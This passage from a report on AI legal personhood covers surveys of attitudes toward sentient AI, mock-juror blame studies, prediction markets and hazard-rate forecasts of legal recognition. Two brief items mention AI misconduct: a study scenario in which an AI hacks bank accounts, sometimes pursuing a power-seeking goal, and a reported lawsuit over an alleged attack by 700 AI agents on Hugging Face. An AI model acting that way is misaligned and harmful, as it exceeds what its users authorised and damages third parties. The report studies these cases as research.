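Unlike historical comparisons, experiments can change one factor while holding the others fixed. But they measure what people say in a survey, and the law may not follow those opinions.

In *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence*, Martínez and Winter (2021) surveyed 1,061 American adults, recruited to be representative of the population. They asked which of nine groups included at least some "persons" whom the law should protect, and told respondents to assume that AI able to feel pleasure and pain existed. Only 33% accepted or leaned towards the view that such AI included persons, the lowest figure for any group, compared with 48% for animals and 54% each for companies and the environment. About 35% thought such an AI should be able to bring a lawsuit in at least some cases, again the lowest figure.

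These answers fit the court record in one respect, because the capacity to feel did not decide who counted as a person. More respondents would count rivers and trees as persons than would count a machine that feels pain. But public opinion is a poor guide to who gets legal protection. On a scale from 0 to 100, respondents rated companies as the best protected of the nine groups, at 80, but as deserving the least protection, at 48. Sentient AI scored just above companies on deserved protection, at 50.

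Legal academics were cautious too. Martínez and Winter cite a survey by Martínez and Kevin Tobia of more than 500 professors at leading American law schools, in which just over 6% thought that some AI systems counted as persons under the law. When Martínez and Winter asked 500 law professors across the English-speaking world about sentient AI, just over a third saw a reasonable legal basis for letting it sue. The gap may mostly reflect the questions, since only the second group was told to assume the AI was sentient. All these surveys date from 2021, before most people had talked to a chatbot like ChatGPT.

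More recently, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues ran four experiments, with 2,702 people in total, that separated autonomy from sentience (*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, 2025). They used descriptions of an imaginary AI assistant called Corion. In the first experiment, 254 people read either that Corion could switch itself on and change its own goals, or that it could do neither. Those who read about the autonomous Corion agreed more strongly that AI systems deserve decent treatment, by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, and rated AI about half a point more harmful. Support for banning advanced AI did not differ significantly between the two groups.

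In the second experiment, 256 people read either that Corion had feelings or that it had none. Those who read that it had feelings also saw AI as more harmful, by about half a point, and their support for bans was about 0.6 points higher. Across all four experiments, sentience increased moral concern for AI more than autonomy did, and autonomy increased the sense of threat more.

Pauketat and colleagues measured moral attitudes towards AI in general and did not ask participants to vote on a law. Still, their results suggest that a convincing display of feeling by an AI system could increase both sympathy for AI and support for banning it. The Ohio bill, which would declare AI systems nonsentient, shows that legislators can respond to the prospect of sentience by trying to rule it out.

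### The wish to punish

When surveyed, people also say they want to punish AI systems. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, gave 3,315 Americans a story about a legal offence in medicine or war. The offender was an AI program, a robot or a human, and was either supervised by a human or completely autonomous. On a scale from 0 to 3, the wish to punish averaged 1.4 for the machines and 2.4 for the humans. Complete autonomy increased the wish to punish, but it explained only about 1% of the variation in the answers, far less than whether the offender was human.

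On average, the respondents opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96 on a scale from −2 to 2) and giving them some physical independence (−0.55), both of which punishment would require. They also doubted that punishment would deter the machines or give anyone retribution, though they thought it might teach the machines to behave better. A smaller survey of 244 people, representative of the population, supported all these findings.

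This is a problem for the idea of an electronic person that pays for its own harms, because such a system would need money and most of these respondents would not let it have any. A legislature could perhaps avoid the objection by calling the money an insurance fund, but Lima and colleagues did not test that.

Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, reviewed the research and found few studies that measured the wish to punish AI. In one, people gave up some of their own money to reduce a computer's share after it had divided a sum unfairly, and recognised only later that money meant nothing to the computer. Ungless and colleagues worry that victims who blame the machine will remain dissatisfied if the law punishes its developer instead. Existing studies do not yet show how strong that feeling is or whether it lasts, so they call for experiments to find out. They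 accept that the law can do without public support on this, though ignoring it altogether may reduce the law's legitimacy somewhat.

### Whom people blame

Two studies from 2026 tested how people divide blame between an AI system and the humans around it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave about 160 British and American participants one of three versions of a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts. Participants rated the user and the AI separately from 0 to 100.

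| What the AI decided | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the user told it to hack | 87 | 47 |
| The method: the user only asked it to make money | 50 | 74 |
| The method and the goal | 49 | 73 |

In Carro and Lagnado's study, people shifted blame to the AI once it chose the method, and giving it a power-seeking goal made no further difference. If real juries and voters react the same way, today's agents may already be autonomous enough to draw most of the blame, since they routinely choose how to carry out a request. When the roles were swapped, so that the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking, people rated the human as the greater cause, even for the same action. Adding a developer to the story made people see the user as less of a cause, but not the AI.

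Nguyen and colleagues examined what happens to that blame when the law will not let the AI bear it. They recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors, and each judged two of four accidents involving AI, such as a fake kidnapping or the loss of business data. The jurors divided the fault between the victim, the company running the AI, the user and the AI. Of the 190 who passed a comprehension check for both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one. Whether jurors blamed the AI had little to do with how far they thought the AI systems they use can plan or feel.

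Three jurors gave identical answers about a leaked manuscript, assigning 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. If the loss were $100,000 and each defendant paid only its own share, the three jurors' second answers would give the victim quite different amounts.

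| How the juror moved the AI's 15% | Victim | Company | User | Victim collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 |
| In proportion to the other shares | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 |
| To the victim and user, with less for the company | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 |

The victim would also collect $75,000 if the AI kept its 15% share and had no money to pay it. So recognising the AI as a defendant would leave the victim no better off than the least favourable juror did, unless the AI had assets or insurance.

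Of the 97 judgments that had given the AI some fault, 71 moved part of that fault to the victim, the user or both, so the company took on less than the AI's full share. Many of these jurors only scaled up everyone's share in proportion. Even allowing for this scaling, 26 of 95 judgments shifted extra blame away from the company. The right measure depends on whether the company should answer for everything its AI does, as an employer generally does for an employee's negligence at work.

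Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrow change in the law. If several parties had used or deployed an AI system without reasonable care, the victim could collect the whole award from any one of them, less the victim's own share. A victim assigned 25% of the responsibility, as one juror decided, would still lose $25,000, so the change would help mainly when the user had no money. The study is also limited because its jurors were paid participants who read a paragraph instead of hearing a trial and decided alone, without deliberating.

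## Published forecasts and how to estimate the timing

The twelve cases show who had to want a change in legal status before it happened, but not when the status of AI might change. Several groups have made numerical forecasts, mostly on websites where anyone can enter a probability or bet on an outcome.

### Forecasting sites

Metaculus collects probabilities from volunteers and scores them after the event. Its question *Will AI be given legal rights or be protected from abuse anywhere* covers the United States before 2035. In December 2024, 213 forecasters put the chance at 22%, with a spread from 12% to 35%. On Manifold, where people bet play money, a market with the same wording stood at 36% in May 2026. The two sites have different users, so the higher figure may not mean that anyone changed their mind.

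Both numbers are hard to use because the question contains the word "or." A state law against mistreating humanoid robots could make the answer yes without giving the robots any rights.

In May 2026, Manifold's page for *Will an animal in the US be recognized as a person* showed odds for that question and several related ones.

| Question | Deadline | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| A US court recognises an animal as a person | Before 2030 | 27% |
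| Some government recognises an AI as a "person" deserving some rights | Before 2029 | 35% |
| Some country grants an AI legal personhood | End of 2030 | 22% |
| AI gets legal rights or protection from abuse in the US | Before 2035 | 36% |
| US federal law recognises AI property rights | Before 2040 | 38% |
| US law protects some AIs against cruelty | Before 2050 | 73% |

Traders gave a 35% chance that a government would recognise an AI as a person before 2029, but only a 22% chance that a country would grant an AI legal personhood by a deadline two years later. The wording may explain part of the gap, since a government can "recognise" a robot in a press release, as Saudi Arabia did with Sophia. Hardly anyone bets on these markets, which probably explains the rest. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) notes that markets become more accurate as more people bet.

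In December 2025, Manifold's *Will the US recognize AI property rights under federal law before 2040?* had five traders and about 430 units of play money in bets. Its unusually careful rules require federal law to let an AI system do at least two of three things: own assets, keep financial accounts, and make transactions in its own name. The rights must also be comparable to those of a company or trust. State laws do not count, which excludes the most obvious route, because American companies get their legal personality from the states. The market's 38% chance that federal lawmakers, regulators or judges will do this within about 13 years looks far too high.

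The rules of a similar market, Manifold's *Will some AIs have a right to own property*, are unclear on a different point. A commenter asked whether it would count if a company owned the property and the company's owners had agreed to do whatever an AI told them. That is close to Bayern's arrangement, and two careful people deciding how to resolve the market could answer differently.

The Manifold market *When will a US court first rule that an AI is legally a person?* had 15 traders and an expected date of 2053 in April 2025. By May 2026 the expected date had moved to 2050. A ruling by any US court would count, even if a higher court later reversed it, so a single trial judge could resolve the market. A ruling that gave an AI a new, limited status would count only if that status carried most of the rights of other legal persons.

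Manifold's *When will US Supreme Court hear a case on AI legal personhood?* had six traders in April 2026, who gave a 10% chance to the 2020s, 45% to the 2030s and 25% to the 2040s. These odds are compatible with a first favourable ruling around 2050, because the justices could hear an earlier case and decide against the AI. The figure for the 2020s seems high. Thaler applied to register his picture in May 2019, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his case almost seven years later. A new personhood case would have to move twice as fast to reach the justices by the end of 2029, and they would then have to agree to hear it.

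### What experts expect the public to think

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including AI researchers, philosophers, professional forecasters and specialists in "digital minds". They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience and with a capacity for wellbeing at least roughly equal to a human's. For the questions about society, respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040 and to describe the world ten years after its creation.

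About 50 people answered these questions. The median respondent expected half of citizens to believe that digital minds should have basic protection from harm, and 30% to support civil rights such as self-ownership. Only one respondent in ten expected a majority to support civil rights. The median estimate of the chance that digital minds' rights would become one of the five most contentious issues in American politics was 37.5%, but the answers varied widely.

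These figures describe opinion, not law, and all assume that someone creates a digital mind. The same respondents gave a median chance of only 40% that this would happen by 2040. Multiplying that by the 37.5% chance of a major political fight over digital minds' rights within the following ten years gives about 15% for both. This is only a rough figure, because medians do not strictly multiply.

The forecast may also be too high. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important, and most respondents reported some connection to communities that take the idea seriously, such as effective altruism. Respondents also pointed out that many people condemn factory farming but still buy its products, so public sympathy might not change the law much.

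### Questions that resolve "yes" when nothing has changed

The Metaculus question *Will the European Parliament pass rules granting AI personhood, among other provisions?* concerned the electronic-persons proposal. Twenty-six forecasters put the chance at 25%, and the question resolved yes, although Parliament had only passed the non-binding 2017 resolution, which asked the Commission to consider "all possible legal solutions" (quoted in *Tool or Colleague?*). No robot gained any legal status. The forecasters scored about 142 points below what they would have earned by answering 50% throughout, but anyone who took "granting AI personhood" literally was right to doubt it.

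A market with far more money in it had a similar problem. Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and humans can only watch, opened in late January 2026. Polymarket, where people bet real money, soon offered a market on whether a Moltbook agent would sue a human by the end of February. *Can An AI Agent Actually Sue You?*, an article on the crypto news site Yellow, reported that the odds rose from 19% to 45% within a day.

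Polymarket's *Moltbook AI agent sues a human by Feb 28* would resolve "yes" if a court filing named an agent as plaintiff, even if a human filed it on the agent's behalf or a judge later dismissed it because the agent had no legal capacity. Traders were therefore predicting only whether anyone would file such a case. Some 1,372 of them traded $663,000, and the last trades priced "yes" at 99.9 cents on the dollar.

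Another Polymarket question, listed on Accrue as *Will AI be charged with a crime before 2027?*, is better drafted because it excludes charges against the company behind the model. But an indictment alone would resolve it as yes, and one prosecutor could obtain that for publicity. A question about legal status should require a statute in force or a ruling that can no longer be appealed.

### The chance that the next ruling succeeds

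Without good forecasts, one can use Laplace's rule of succession to estimate from past rulings the chance that the next one will favour an AI system. The rule assumes that every ruling has the same unknown chance *p* of going in the AI system's favour, and that at the outset every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance of *n* refusals in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Averaging *p* with those weights gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that the next ruling will favour the AI system. With *s* successes in *n* rulings, the chance is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

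There have been about fifteen refusals. Eleven concern DABUS patents, two concern Thaler's picture in the United States and India, and one is the Hangzhou judgment on the chatbot's promise. The last is Vermont Superior Court's *Seth Brunell v. Open AI Opco, LLC* (2026). In March 2026 Brunell asked for an emergency order to stop OpenAI from altering its software, because he believed that four "entities" in it, named Alara, Lyra, Kael and Ember, would be harmed or lost. Judge Daniel Richardson refused, writing that the motion skipped "several ontological and legal steps" and that in any case Brunell, who is not a lawyer, could not bring claims on behalf of someone or something else.

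With *n* = 15 the rule gives 1/17, or about 6%. Counting the South African patent as a success would give 2/18, or 11%.

Both figures apply to the next ruling, not the next year. On the same assumptions, the chance of at least one success in the next ten rulings would be 10/26, or 38%, which few lawyers would believe.

The main problem is that the rulings are not independent, since thirteen of the fifteen came from Thaler's campaign. If those thirteen count as one, *n* falls to 3 and the estimate rises to 1/5, or 20%. It rises because the formula starts from an even chance before any ruling, and fewer refusals lower it less. Nobody who knew patent law in 2018 would have given Thaler's first application an even chance. If the starting chance is 1 in 100, the matching formula is 1/(*n* + 100), which gives 0.9% after fifteen refusals and 1.0% after three. The estimate therefore depends more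 on the assumed starting chance than on the record of refusals.

Because the cases are not independent, no single probability applies to every new case. If Thaler filed the same patent application in another country whose statute has the same wording, his chance of success would be well under 1%. The fifteen refusals are weak evidence about a claim under a law that no court has interpreted.

### From one country to 190

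A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. If the rate is *h*, the chance that the event happens within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵗ. Suppose, as an illustration, that each country has a 0.2% chance each year of giving AI systems limited legal personality. The chance that a particular country does so within ten years is 1 − 0.998¹⁰, or about 2%. The chance that at least one of 190 countries does so in that time, if they act independently, is 1 − 0.998¹⁹⁰⁰, or about 98%.

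The same rate makes the event look very unlikely in any one named country but nearly certain to happen somewhere. Ehrett, who opposes AI personhood, writes that recognition in at least some jurisdictions may be "a matter of time". Someone could agree and still think recognition very unlikely in their own country.

The 98% is not believable, though, because countries do not act independently. They copy each other's statutes and react to the same inventions and disasters. This correlation greatly reduces the probability that at least one country will act, but leaves the probability for any single country almost unchanged.

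| Assumption | One named country in ten years | At least one of 190 in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All countries independent | 2% | 98% |
| 20 groups of countries that each move together | 2% | 33% |
| 10% chance that the idea catches on worldwide | About 2% | 26% |
| All countries move together | 2% | 2% |

The third row assumes that each country's rate is 1.9% a year if the idea catches on and 0.01% if it does not, so the average is still about 0.2%.

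Recent history is also evidence against the first row. Almost nine years have passed since the start of 2018, the year after the European Parliament's resolution. If each country had an independent 0.2% chance of recognising AI systems each year, three or four would probably have done so by now, and the chance that none had would be about 3%. Either the true rate is much lower or countries' decisions are strongly correlated, and probably both.

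### How long earlier changes took

Hazard rates also don't show that some claims move much faster than others. The table counts time from the first serious claim or attempt, which for DAOs was 2016, when the best-known early DAO launched.

| Change | From first claim to recognition | From first adopter to others |
|---|---|---|
| Company registration without a special charter | Start unclear | New York 1811, Britain 1844: 33 years |
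| Companies as citizens in US federal courts | 1809 to 1844: 35 years | Nationwide at once |
| Legal personality for the Whanganui River | 1870s to 2017: about 140 years | One Indian court the same month, suspended by July |
| DAOs as companies | 2016 to 2021: 5 years | Wyoming 2021, Marshall Islands 2022: 1 year |
| Bans on AI personhood | February to July 2022: 5 months | Idaho 2022, three more states by April 2026 |
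| Habeas corpus for animals in the US | 13 years so far | None |
| AI systems as inventors | 8 years so far | None lasting |

An average of only the completed waits would leave out the last two rows and make legal change look faster than it is. Including claims that people gave up or never brought would lengthen the average further.

Legislators moved quickly when they wanted the change themselves, or when a business group asked for it and few people objected. *Beyond Personhood* traces legal personality from Roman law to rivers and argues that it has served practical purposes of government and has not tracked moral agency, which fits the quick cases. Change was slow when someone powerful opposed the claimants, or when the claimants needed judges to read an old text in a new way.

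How fast a legal change spreads between states depends on similar things. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* dates Idaho's ban to July 2022 and Utah's to January 2024, 18 months apart. A company law that brought in registration fees might spread about as fast, since states compete for companies. A ruling that gave an AI system rights for its own sake would give other states no such incentive to follow.

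### Adjusting for faster AI progress

During most of these waits, the entity in question hardly changed. AI systems change every few months, and forecasts of AI progress have changed too. Caviola and Saad note that the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system moved from 2055 to 2033 between January 2022 and June 2025. In June 2026, a different Metaculus question, on the first "weakly general" system, had a median of June 2028 and a range from November 2026 to March 2032. Legal forecasts from 2024, including the 22%, may therefore be based on slower progress than people now expect.

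The hazard rate is roughly the number of serious claims a year multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds. Better AI should increase the number of claims, because more agents will hold money, make deals and cause losses. If each claim independently had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 10% with ten claims and 26% with thirty.

Better AI has much less effect on the chance that each claim succeeds, at least in court, where proof of autonomy has so far made little difference. Court cases also take years. A dispute that begins in 2027 and takes as long as Thaler's copyright claim would end in 2033 or 2034. Faster AI progress should therefore raise estimates for 2035 more than estimates for 2030.

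Over the centuries legal systems have extended rights to foreigners, women and the poor, and Forrest describes how gender, race and national origin have affected who counted as a person in American law. This history is limited evidence that AI systems will come next, because those changes corrected the exclusion of human beings. American judges refused to extend the pattern even to an elephant whose intelligence nobody disputed.

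### Adjusting for bans and for a disaster

Exclusion statutes lower the chance of recognition less than their number suggests, because recognition by one state is enough. Suppose the chance that at least one of the 50 states gives AI systems limited personality by some date is 10%, spread evenly and independently across the states. Removing the four states with bans cuts the chance to 9.2%, and removing all twelve that have considered such bills cuts it to 7.7%. The true reduction is probably smaller, since the states that pass bans were unlikely to recognise AI systems anyway. A federal ban would lower the chance much more. The state bans show which way legislators lean when they consider the subject.

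A disaster caused by an AI agent could have the opposite effect, but only if the agent has no owner, because otherwise the victims and the state have someone to sue. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over an alleged attack by 700 of its AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. However serious the attack was, the case needs no new kind of defendant.

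Suppose there is a 20% chance that, by 2035, an agent nobody can trace to an owner causes a loss large enough to dominate the news, and a 15% chance that some country would respond by making AI systems themselves liable. The possibility of such a disaster would then add 3 percentage points to the forecast. The 15% may be too high, because legislators could instead make developers pay, require registration of agents or ban anonymous ones, all of which would be easier to explain to voters. The disaster might also lead to more bans on AI personhood, which would lower the chances of the other kinds of attribution.

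### Ranges for the five kinds

The ranges below are judgments informed by the calculations above. Each gives the chance that an event happens in at least one country, or in one of its states or provinces. Only a statute in force or a ruling that can no longer be appealed counts, so bills, announcements, court filings and unexamined register entries do not. The ranges assume that AI keeps improving at roughly its recent pace, that courts and legislatures keep working much as they do now, and that no treaty forbids AI personhood.

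| Kind of attribution | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| A ruling that binds a user to terms an AI agent negotiated unaided | 75–95% | 90–99% |
| Credit as an author or inventor | 1–4% | 3–10% |
| Duties of its own | 1–4% | 4–12% |
| Limited personality | 2–8% | 8–25% |
| Rights for its own sake | 0.5–2% | 1–6% |

The first row describes a narrow test, because the law already gives software's actions legal effect for its users. The main uncertainty is whether a dispute over a deal made by a language-model agent will reach a final judgment before the parties settle. Small claims like Moffatt's against Air Canada, which was decided about 15 months after the grandmother's death, seem the most likely source of such a judgment. The main risk to the forecast is a run of cases in which judges cancel the deals for mistake, as Jonathan Mance would have done in *Quoine*.

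For an AI to be credited as an author or inventor, a court would have to read "person" or "inventor" more broadly than almost every judge has so far, or a legislature would have to change the word. The next chances are Thaler's appeals in Canada and India. The Delhi judge could accept the picture for copyright by crediting Thaler, but that would not count as crediting an AI. The 2035 range allows for a small country rewriting its patent law to attract AI firms, although companies can already get patents by naming a human. Counting the South African patent would make the chance 100%, because that patent has already been granted.

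An AI system would have legal duties of its own only under something like the law-following scheme of O'Keefe and colleagues, or if a court ruled against it for breaking a legal rule. Governments can get most of the scheme's benefit by requiring in their software contracts that systems follow the law, which would place no duty on the systems themselves. Much of the 2035 range comes from the disaster scenario. A statute that let claimants seize an abandoned agent's money, as courts seize ships, would count only if it also treated the agent as having broken a duty.

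Limited personality has the widest range for 2035 because it depends on a few legislators and on exact wording. To meet the test, a legal entity must hold assets and go to court while software runs it and no human owns it or answers for it. Argentina's original bill might have met this test for some companies, but with the responsible person that Bullrich announced in August, it probably would not. If the test required only a law that expressly lets AI run a company while a human answers for it, the chance by 2030 would be perhaps 40% to 70%, mostly because of Argentina.

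The strict 2035 range implies an average worldwide hazard of about 1% to 3% a year. Even at 3% a year, the chance of nine years without any recognition is about three in four, so the quiet period since 2017 does not rule out the top of the range. Manifold's 22% by 2030 is well above the strict range, but its traders could well accept a symbolic grant like Sophia's, or a company law like Argentina's, as recognition. For a randomly chosen country, the chance by 2035 would be far below 1% on any of these assumptions.

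Rights for an AI's own sake come last because several conditions would have to be met in succession. According to Richardson, Brunell's motion, an early attempt, lacked proof that the entities existed, that they had a will and rights of their own, or that anyone could speak for them. Caviola and Saad's respondents gave a median 20% chance that a digital mind would exist by 2030, and they expected most citizens to oppose civil rights for digital minds even ten years after one existed. The most likely path is for one sympathetic judge to rule in an AI's favor in a country whose courts have already extended the idea of a subject of rights, as Judge Mauricio did for Cecilia, and for the defendant not to appeal.

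A law that only forbids mistreating AI systems would be much easier to pass, since legislators could defend it as protecting children or public decency. There might be a 10% to 25% chance that one passes somewhere in the world by 2035. If an American state passed one, the Metaculus question on legal rights or protection from abuse would probably resolve yes.
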